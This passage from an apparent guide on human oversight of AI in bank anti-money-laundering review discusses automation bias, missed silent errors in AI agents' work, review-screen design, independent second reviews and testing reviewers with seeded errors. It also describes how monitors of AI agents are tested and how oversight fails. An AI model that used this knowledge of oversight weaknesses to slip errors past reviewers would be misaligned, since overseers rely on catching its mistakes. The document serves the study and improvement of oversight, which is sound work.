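Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had caught the error. In the first three tasks, their average confidence rating was 4.30 when they had caught it and 4.12 when they had not. In the last three, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Activity was no better as a guide. Participants who fixed the error spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who did not, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A bank that measured its analysts' diligence by counting clicks could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

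Many participants treated the passing checks as sufficient. One said that when the checks and their own tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." The rarity of errors cannot explain the results, because four of the six tasks contained an error.

The share of silent errors that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks exposed the error, and participants recognised it more often. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement. The share fixed also varied with the error, from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest, so the overall figure of 39% is weak evidence of how often people catch agents' errors outside these six tasks.

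### Workload, repeated approvals and loss of skill

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without evaluating it carefully. Several said they checked less when they were in a hurry or thought the task unimportant. Some did so deliberately, while others realized they were checking less only when something went wrong. One checked the system's work at first but stopped after it had done well for a while.

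In the experiment, participants' attention may have faded after a single correct task. When a silent error came directly after a task with a visible failure, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the finding is only suggestive. But an analyst may see dozens of correct outputs between two errors, which leaves far more time for attention to fade.

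Review time is easier to manage. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time needed to make the repair, so the figures do not prove that longer reviews catch more errors, but they are a reason to scrutinize daily targets. An analyst who must clear 80 alerts in eight hours has an average of six minutes for each if they take no breaks, however complicated the cases are.

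Skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience of working with AI agents made no measurable difference, so a bank should not assume that frequent users of an AI tool are good at checking its output.

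Automation may also wear down the skills reviewers need. One interviewee said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." That is one person's impression, and the experiment was too short to measure a decline. At a bank, new staff would also be at risk. If automated triage closes the simple alerts, junior analysts lose the cases from which their predecessors learned to recognize ordinary business.

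### Incentives that reward speed

Checking an output can take longer than producing it. Patrick Hall, of the George Washington University School of Business, gave American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then needs 11 hours to verify them. An organisation that bought the agent to save money will be tempted to shorten the review.

Individual analysts may face a similar choice. Escalating an alert means more investigation and perhaps a written report. If a manager sets a target for completed cases, closing the alert is the faster way to meet it. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert will probably never hear about the mistake.

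American Banker also reports that Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 US bank professionals on which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first with 34%, followed by misaligned incentives with 27%, a skills gap with 21%, and shadow AI, the use of AI tools without approval, with 17%. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks, and the survey measures respondents' concerns, not how often reviewers defer to AI. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the company, connected the top two answers, saying that staff whose employer rewards speed will probably defer to the AI.

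Rewards can also improve detection. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards than when all earned the same. How often a target appeared still had a stronger effect than its reward. A bank that gave more weight to missed cases in its appraisals might improve detection, but it probably would not cancel out the effect of rarity.

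Telling people that they are accountable may achieve little. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

### Rejecting good and bad advice alike

Reviewers can also fail by overriding a system without distinguishing its good outputs from its bad ones. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people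 who had already done an arithmetic task and decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they chose applicants who had done well on the task or repaid more.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

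The professionals followed both systems equally, but neither very closely. Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. The Commission's summaries describe the result differently. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one.

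Even this weak influence changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove the bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, equally with and without AI.

The experiment's participants are harder to blame because most of them would have earned more by following either AI every time, including the discriminatory one. In later interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Paying reviewers for predicting performance can conflict with their duty to prevent discrimination.

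The experiment also shows why a bank cannot judge supervision by its override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer reverses 45% of them at random. The reviewer corrects about 22 of the 50 errors but also reverses about 428 of the 950 correct recommendations. Wrong decisions rise from 50 to about 455, yet the reviewer would seem very independent if judged by the override rate.

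### When people do catch errors

Some reviewers do much better. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied call screeners at a US child-welfare agency, who decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made the agency's software show some wrong risk scores. The screeners often overrode these scores, and were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one. They were trained staff making real decisions, so the study is closer to compliance work than most laboratory experiments are.

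A likely reason is that the screeners knew what the caller had reported, which the score did not take into account. The Michigan investigators who relied on the same averaged wages as the software had no such advantage. But separate information does not guarantee a good review, since the pilots who shut down their engines also had other indicators to consult.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues statistically combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Working together led to losses in tasks that required a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating something.

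Compliance review consists mostly of decisions, so a bank should find out which types of alert its analysts judge more accurately than the model does. Analysts might be better at judging an unusual business explanation but worse at comparing thousands of names. Giving them the same power to override the model in both tasks could improve decisions in the first and worsen them in the second.

The comparison should also weigh errors by their cost. Given the invented bank's costs, a review that catches one missed case but sends 20 harmless alerts for a second look saves money, even though it lowers accuracy.

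### What laboratory results leave open

None of these experiments observed compliance analysts working through real alerts. Some of the differences, though not all, suggest that analysts could catch more errors than the participants did. Analysts know their work better than a student knows a flight simulation learned the same day. They can ask a colleague, and they may lose their jobs over a serious mistake, whereas one participant in the coding experiment said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

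Other differences suggest that analysts could catch fewer errors than people in experiments do. Participants know that someone is studying them, and their session soon ends, while an analyst does similar work every day for years. Errors were also far more common in the laboratory. Skitka's aid failed in 12 of 100 events, but only one in 200 of the invented bank's closed alerts was reportable.

Bank analysts may also get less feedback than the coding participants, who improved after seeing their results halfway through. An analyst who wrongly closes a laundering alert may never learn of the mistake. Even the banking and human resources professionals in the European experiment complained that they could not tell whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right.

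In laboratory experiments, researchers also know which outputs are wrong, because they planted the errors. In laundering cases, two experienced investigators may disagree about whether a pattern is suspicious, and nobody can settle the question without evidence from outside the bank. This uncertainty may make it easier for an analyst to accept the system's output, and experiments with clear answers leave it out. A bank should therefore use the experiments to decide which mistakes to look for, and measure its own analysts to learn how often they make them.

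## Setting up a review that can change the decision

Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. Its screen shows a risk level, with one button to confirm it and another to modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rates high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may still be right to agree, since 18% could be well above the average, but the screen lets them finish a case without forming a judgement.

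A bank can design its review to make that harder. Nearly every improvement takes analysts' time, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### What the reviewer sees

An analyst needs the original records, and each claim in the system's summary should link to the record it came from. Otherwise the analyst is in the position of the Michigan investigators, who relied on the same averaged wages as the software.

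Reviewers can miss errors even with the records on the screen. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each screen showed the original table and the rules for choosing a figure. Participants corrected 82% of the figures with a wrong digit, but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules. The comparison rests on a handful of tables, but it suggests that it may help to turn a rule into a question about the case, such as "Which record shows who received this wire?"

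The screen should also show the system's known weaknesses. General warnings did little in the flight experiments. A specific warning, such as "this feed often omits the destination country", is probably more useful because the analyst can check that field.

The wording of the system's output matters too. In *Just Following AI Orders*, people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. When a biased algorithm recommended an action, both clinicians and non-experts chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When its output was a descriptive flag, they kept to their original, unbiased decisions. The journal version, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, reports a sample of 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. For the furniture shop, a descriptive flag would be "five cash deposits of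 $8,000 in two weeks", and a recommendation would be "escalate" or "close".

### Recording a judgement before seeing the verdict

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

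| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The three forcing designs made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but people without any AI still did best on the meals where the suggestion was wrong. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting. Participants who liked and trusted the tool more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a bank should not choose a review screen by asking analysts which one they prefer.

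Agudo and colleagues tested whether people judge better before or after seeing an AI's verdict. They asked 150 people to judge defendants from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI. In the one case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its verdict were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. But the first group then saw the verdict and could confirm or change their own judgement. After that step, only 43.2% of them were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group, a difference that may be due to chance. In the two cases where the AI was right, people did better if they saw its verdict first.

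People can therefore form a correct judgement and then give it up. To prevent this, the bank can save the analyst's first judgement. If it differs from the system's verdict, a second analyst can review the case without seeing either. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which covered ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, combining independent human and AI judgements gave better results than having the AI advise the person. People could not distinguish good advice from bad well enough, and overall they used the advice too little.

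Not every test favours judging first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians who got the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, and those who got it second scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders was not significant. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Judging first mainly protects against wrong verdicts, so it makes most sense for cases where following one would do serious harm.

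### When explanations help

*AI Watchdog* also summarises five experiments with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests this is because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. An analyst can quickly confirm the statement "the shop paid this supplier six times last year" if it links to the payments. Checking a paragraph about what is normal in the furniture trade could take longer than investigating the alert.

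*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a test close to compliance work. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases, 500 in each condition. With the transaction data alone, they averaged 79 seconds per purchase. When they also had a model's fraud score, they averaged 51 seconds and still caught about 49% of the frauds. These averages count each escalation as ten extra minutes, and most of the saving came from escalations falling from 5.9% to 2.2% of purchases.

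Adding an explanation of the score slowed the analysts to between 58 and 67 seconds and made them more confident, but it did not improve their decisions. With one explanation method, they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they had only the score. Explanations that listed random features led to equally good decisions.

These results are not conclusive, because the study had three analysts and a fixed order of conditions. But an earlier study with the same analysts reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations using data in which half of the purchases were fraudulent, when the real share was 15%. A bank that tests an explanation tool should therefore use a realistic mix of cases and measure the analysts' decisions, not how helpful they say the tool is.

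*Who Does What?* cites research in which explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled both tutors and laypeople, whether the suggestions came as a label, written reasoning or highlighted text. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises the many tools that explain only the option they recommend. An analyst deciding whether to close the shop's alert also needs to see the evidence for escalating it.

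### How many minutes each alert gets

Suppose the invented bank employs ten analysts who each work 220 eight-hour days a year. Together they have 17,600 hours to review 20,000 alerts, or about 53 minutes per alert. If the number of alerts doubles and the bank hires nobody, they have about 26 minutes per alert.

Even 53 minutes per alert is optimistic, because it leaves analysts no time for other work. If each of the bank's 1,600 reports takes four hours to write, analysts have about 34 minutes left for each alert. If alerts and reports both double, they have only seven minutes.

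*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but the experts relied more on the AI and made larger errors when they were rushed.

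Before a bank lowers a threshold or adds a rule, it should calculate how many minutes analysts will have for each alert. If that is too few, it can hire more analysts or stop opening the least risky types of alert. Managers can see the drop in coverage when analysts open fewer alerts, but they may not notice if analysts rush every review instead, because coverage stays the same.

### Second reviewers who have seen the same verdict

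A second reviewer adds less than expected if the same misleading summary has influenced both reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) treats independence as a property of a pair of checkers that has to be measured for each pair. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine.

Suppose two analysts each miss 20% of reportable alerts. If their errors are independent, both miss 4% of them. Now suppose the system's summary is misleading in half of the reportable alerts, and each analyst misses 40% of those and none of the others. Each still misses 20% overall, but if their errors are independent within the misleading half, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of that half, or 8% of all reportable alerts. Ghanem's measure of shared failure divides the observed rate at which both miss an alert by the rate expected if their errors were independent,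 which here gives 8% ÷ 4% = 2.

At the invented bank, having a second analyst review all 18,400 alerts that the first did not report would cost $736,000. An independent analyst would find 320 of the 400 missed cases, at $2,300 per case found. An analyst who had seen the same misleading summaries as the first would find 240, at about $3,070 each. Both are well below the assumed $10,000 cost of a miss, so even an imperfect second review would be worthwhile. But the bank would have to budget for more staff, because if the same ten analysts did both reviews, the time per review would fall to about 28 minutes and both reviews might get worse.

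The software should hide the automated verdict and the first analyst's notes until the second analyst has recorded a judgement, to keep the second review as independent as possible. In important cases, the second analyst should also consult a different source, such as the payment system instead of the monitoring software's copy.

### Authority, reasons and rewards

An analyst who disagrees with the system must have the authority to hold a payment, request documents and keep the alert open while waiting for them, without asking the manager responsible for clearing the queue.

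Disagreeing should also take no more effort than agreeing. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This half made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. But a bank would still be worse off, because missing an error does it more harm than rejecting a correct figure.

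One remedy is to require analysts to give a short reason for every decision, even when they agree with the system. At two minutes each, reasons for 20,000 alerts would take 667 hours, or about 4% of the analysts' working time for the year. Beck and colleagues did not test this remedy, and analysts could start pasting in standard phrases. Requiring them to name the record they based the decision on would make that harder.

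A bonus is unlikely to make up for poor working conditions. Beck and colleagues offered some participants an extra £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no consistent effect, but the sum was small and people may already have been doing their best. A bank should first stop penalising analysts for slow, careful work. It can assess them on a sample of their decisions instead of the number of cases they close, and treat a growing queue as a staffing problem.

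### Rotation and practice without the system

Analysts who check the same type of output every day may stop looking closely. Leigh Coney, the consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends rotating reviews among teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for errors and occasionally bringing in outside experts. He gives no trial results for these suggestions. Beck and colleagues' findings give some support to appointing a sceptic, because participants with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors, although they also rejected more correct figures.

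Rotation has a drawback, since an analyst who knows a group of customers may recognise a payment that a newcomer would not. A bank could rotate analysts every few months among types of alert they have trained on, and keep one experienced person in each group.

Analysts also need practice without the system. If one alert in 20 arrived with no score or summary, each analyst would handle about 100 such alerts a year. If each took 20 minutes longer than usual, they would take up about 2% of the team's time. The bank could also use these alerts to see whether analysts do better or worse without the system. Analysts who have used it for a long time may still repeat its mistakes when working without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes this effect. New staff should therefore do unaided cases before they start using the system.

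### Before, during or after the action

A person can approve an action in advance, stop it during a delay or review it afterwards. These options differ mainly in what happens if nobody checks the action.

| Timing | If nobody looks | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Nothing happens, and the customer may wait | Actions that are irreversible or do serious harm, such as a fraud accusation |
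| Delay in which a person can stop the action | The action goes ahead | Actions that the bank can undo at some cost, such as a limit on an account |
| Review afterwards | The action stands | Actions that the bank can undo easily, such as closing a low-risk alert |

A delay protects people only if reviewers can keep up. At 53 minutes per case, the ten analysts can examine about 91 cases a day. If the system proposed 200 account limits a day, each with a one-day delay, more than half would take effect without review even if the analysts did nothing else.

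Reversing a decision doesn't always undo its harm. An agency can repay a benefit that it wrongly stopped, but by then the family may have lost its home. Such decisions need approval before they take effect. Closing an alert can be reversed only until the money leaves the account, so any review after the closure has to happen before then.

Ghanem's criteria for human involvement include urgency as well as reversibility and consequences. If a payment looks fraudulent, the money could be lost while the software waits for approval to block it, but refusing the payment permanently could harm an honest customer. The software can instead hold the payment briefly while a person decides whether to release it. A hold can also cause harm, particularly if the payment is someone's wages, so it needs a time limit and someone on duty to decide within it.

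### Correcting an agent partway through a case

When an agent works in several steps, a reviewer may correct one step and let the agent continue. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (November 2026), Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested whether this repairs the steps that follow. They gave AI systems patients' records in stages, so each decision used only the information available at that point. They then went back to a system's first error and had it continue from there with different kinds of feedback. Physicians and other clinically trained reviewers rated the results for 150 such errors.

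| Result | "Reject and reconsider" | Correction with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next step | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| New, unrelated and potentially harmful problem within two steps | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The fuller correction stated the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Its content made it effective, since it worked equally well as a structured form and as ordinary prose.

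Only 39.6% of the corrected cases ended in a safe recovery, in which the error was gone, the next decision was at least defensible and no new potentially harmful problem appeared within two steps. In another 21.4%, the system fixed the error but a new problem then appeared. Few of the corrections were themselves risky. Chen and colleagues think the systems may have kept following corrections after new evidence had made them out of date.

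The study used past records, so no patients were at risk, and clinicians often disagreed about what counted as potentially harmful. Two thirds of the errors came from sources on which only smaller, self-hosted models ran, and current models may recover better. Even so, an analyst who rejects a result because an anti-money-laundering agent confused two companies should also name the right company, link to the record that identifies it, and have the agent redo every step that used the wrong one. Someone should then check the new conclusion as if it came from a fresh investigation.

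### When checking takes longer than the work

People often object that thorough checking can use up all the time that automation saves, as in Patrick Hall's example of the loan documents, and sometimes they are right. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (2026) cites queue models in which review and rework absorb the gains from faster execution.

A bank can test this for each type of case:

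time saved = manual time − checking time − (share redone × manual time).

Suppose an investigation takes 53 minutes by hand. If checking an agent's version takes 30 minutes and one in five has to be redone, the agent saves about 12 minutes per investigation on average. If checking takes 45 minutes and the same share has to be redone, the agent adds about three minutes. In that case, the bank should improve the tool, use it for a different task or go back to doing the work by hand. To know whether the agent saves time, the bank has to record checking time, which Hall told American Banker is easy to leave out of a success story.

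One reply to the objection is to make checking easier, for example by linking each claim to its source. Another is to check thoroughly only where an error would do serious harm, and to sample the rest. Automation can also be worthwhile without saving time if it improves decisions.

Simply shortening the check usually costs more than it saves. A check takes 53 minutes and costs $40, so cutting 20 minutes saves about $15 per alert. With one in ten opened alerts reportable and each miss costing $10,000, the cut loses money if it lowers the analysts' catch rate by more than 1.5 percentage points.

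### One review screen, redesigned

Suppose an analyst receives the furniture shop's alert, which an agent has recommended closing. The file contains no evidence of a closing-down sale, and the data feed has dropped the wire transfer's destination country.

| Poor screen | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|
| Opens with "Risk score 40. Recommendation: close" | Opens with the deposits, the wire and the customer file, and hides the score and recommendation |
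| Says "Cash from a closing-down sale, wire to a supplier" | Links each claim to a record, or marks it "no record found" |
| Leaves out the blank country field | Shows "destination country missing from data feed" |
| Gives reasons only for closing the alert | Lists the evidence for closing it and for escalating it |
| Closes the alert with one click, but requires a form to escalate it | Asks for one sentence and one record, whatever the decision |
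| Counts down the alerts left for the day | Has no countdown, and lets the analyst hold the alert while waiting for documents |

On the poor screen, the analyst reads a plausible story and clicks "confirm". On the redesigned screen, the analyst first sees five deposits just below the reporting limit and a wire to an unknown country, and records "escalate". The agent's recommendation appears only after that, with "no record found" beside its mention of a closing-down sale. Because the analyst and the agent disagree, the alert goes to a second analyst, who sees neither verdict and looks up the recipient in the payment system.

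No study has tested all these changes together. The bank could give the new screen to a randomly chosen half of its analysts and compare how many errors each group catches, how many good recommendations it rejects and how long its reviews take.

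## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

The bank can compare the two screens by placing seeded cases, which contain known errors, among the real work and counting how many of the errors reviewers find with each screen.

Companies that develop the most advanced AI have begun to plant flaws in agents' work to test their automated monitors. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Forensic laboratories and airports have more experience testing people this way.

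### Planting an error

The Houston Forensic Science Center analyses evidence, mostly for the city's police. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's quality team invented cases and sent them through the police property room like real ones. Analysts completed 901 of these cases by the end of 2018 and recognised 51 as tests.

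All 901 tests counted as satisfactory, including a drug case in which a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for fingerprint processing. The laboratory then added a third check. A bank should therefore decide in advance which parts of a decision it will score.

The best seeded cases are errors the bank has already found, with names and amounts changed. They should vary in type and difficulty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71. Every reviewer missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. People may do better, but a bank should include some cases with missing information to find out.

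The mix of errors affects the overall catch rate. Suppose analysts catch 45 of 50 wrong figures and 35 of 50 omissions, or 80% overall. If four fifths of the system's real errors are omissions and the rest are wrong figures, the expected catch rate in practice is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%.

The test also needs correct outputs, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes a clean copy of each paper for this purpose. Suppose team A catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs, while team B catches 90% and rejects 40%. If 1,000 of 20,000 outputs are wrong, B catches 100 more errors but rejects 6,650 more correct outputs. At $40 for each second look, that is $2,660 per extra error caught. The invented bank would pay that to catch a missed report but not a misspelled address.

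How often to plant errors is a compromise. Houston aimed for 5% of each section's monthly casework. Suppose the invented bank seeds 40 cases a month, or 480 a year, among 20,000 real ones. If its agent gets 0.5% of the real cases wrong, seeding makes errors nearly six times as common. That may keep analysts alert, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But the bank cannot assume that analysts would keep catching errors at the measured rate if it stopped the tests.

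Seeded cases must not have real consequences. Houston put its fake fingerprints only in a local database, under aliases, and only for types of crime where examiners do not search state or federal records. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests occasionally injecting wrong proposals into an agent's work and intercepting them before they take effect. A bank would have to intercept reports, customer letters and account restrictions, and keep the cases out of its statistics and training data. If the bank intercepts a report only just before filing, it also tests the committee that approves filings.

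After each case, the bank should check its own answer, then tell the analyst that the case was a test and which record revealed the error. Houston's quality team once expected a sample to contain only cocaine, but the analyst also found methamphetamine. The analyst was right, because the team had contaminated the sample.

### Projected weapons in real luggage

Airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into scans of passengers' bags. The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

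*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests security officers by adding images of threats to the X-ray images of some bags, typically 1% to 4%. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a test. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the added image. The European Union requires extra training for officers who score below a threshold.

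Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell a good officer from a poor one. They measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory training, and reaching that took 214 tests on average.

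The tests became less informative as scores rose. Once officers found more than about 90% of the images, their scores differed little. The number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last.

The airport also had people try to smuggle real prohibited items through security, and officers caught 79% of the 1,184 attempts. Officers who did better on projected images also did better on these tests. An officer who scored one standard deviation higher on the images had almost 50% higher odds of catching an attempt, enough to raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation between the two kinds of performance in one dataset and none in another.

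Officers found a larger share of the projected images than of the smuggled items, so an officer who scores 90% would not necessarily find 90% of real threats. Scores are more useful for comparing officers or tracking a group over time.

It is less clear whether the system improves detection. Scores rose over the four years, but experience, training, staff selection or familiarity with the stored images could explain the rise. Every officer worked with projected images, so the study had no comparison group.

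### How many seeded cases are enough

Suppose the invented bank's analysts catch 80 of 100 seeded errors. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate, using the standard Wilson method for proportions, is about 71% to 87%. If they catch 320 of 400, the interval narrows to 76% to 84%. If they catch 16 of only 20 seeded errors of a single type, the interval for that type is 58% to 92%, which is too wide to be much use.

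These intervals are calculated as if each case were an independent test. If all 100 are variations on five stories, or two analysts handled most of them, the real uncertainty is greater.

Comparing two teams takes more cases than most people expect. If their true catch rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each team needs roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

seeded errors. The factor 7.85 gives the bank an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists.

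| True catch rates | Seeded errors per team |
|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | about 80 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |

With only 100 cases per team, the bank would have a 37% chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 70%. It should give both teams the same cases, or one may look better only because its cases were easier.

The same numbers apply to comparing this year's catch rate with last year's. To detect a drop sooner, the bank can set a monthly alarm. If it seeds 40 errors a month and analysts normally catch 80% of them, an alarm that goes off when they catch 26 or fewer will give a false warning in only about 2% of months. If the catch rate falls to 60%, the alarm will go off in 79% of months, so the bank would probably notice the drop in the first month. If the rate falls to 70%, the alarm will go off in only 30% of months, with a 65% chance of going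 off at least once in three months.

With ten analysts, 480 cases a year is only 48 each. If an analyst caught 38 of them, the interval for that analyst's catch rate would be 66% to 88%. The bank can judge the whole team on these results, but should not rank individual analysts because their intervals are too wide.

### What overrides, review times and disagreements can show

Organisations already record how often reviewers change an output, how long they take and how often they disagree. These figures take little effort to collect but are hard to interpret without an independent measure of the system's errors.

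Suppose an agent at the invented bank recommends closing or escalating each of the 20,000 alerts, and careful re-examination of a random sample shows that 5% of its recommendations are wrong. At that rate, it makes 1,000 errors across all the alerts. If analysts override 0.2% of the recommendations, or 40, they catch at most 4% of the errors and miss at least 960.

More generally:

catch rate = override rate × share of overrides that are right ÷ system's error rate.

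Analysts can override as many recommendations as are wrong and still miss most of the errors. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong and analysts override 5%. If senior investigators confirm only 30% of those overrides, the analysts have caught 30% of the errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to log each override with its reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends auditing a sample of cases where analysts agreed with the system, since any errors they missed will be among those cases.

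Review time is better evidence of a poor review than of a good one. An analyst who closes a 30-page file in 40 seconds has not read it, but one who keeps it open for an hour may have been doing something else. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* considers approval times together with how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. If staff approve everything by reflex, it classifies the agent as working without case-by-case approval, even if the settings require that approval.

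Counting how many relevant records a reviewer opened may be more useful. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked financial summaries for planted errors. It caught a third of them with one lookup per summary and all of them with nine. The experiment did not involve people, who can open the right record and still misread it.

Disagreement can come from difficult cases as well as from careless work. In Houston, a second firearms examiner sometimes re-examined evidence without seeing the first one's conclusions. The examiners disagreed in eight of 40 cases and settled all eight by discussion. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Guarded Commits* that disagreement with a recorded decision does not measure whether that decision was correct.

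A change in how often analysts disagree with the agent can still be a useful clue. If analysts record a judgement before they see the agent's verdict, the bank can compare their first and final decisions. If the first decisions differ from the agent's as often as before but the final ones almost never do, the analysts are probably deferring to the agent. If the first decisions also differ less often, the agent may have improved, or the analysts may have learned to judge cases the way it does.

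In July 2026 Ghanem proposed a set of indicators that combines these figures with seeded errors.

| What effective review requires | Proposed indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded errors when reviewers work without the system |
| Time | Median review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgement before the verdict | Share of decisions with a recorded first judgement, and how often it differs from the verdict |
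| Vigilance | Catch rate over time, and override rate compared with the system's measured error rate |
| Independence | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| Power to stop the system | Time taken to stop it in drills |

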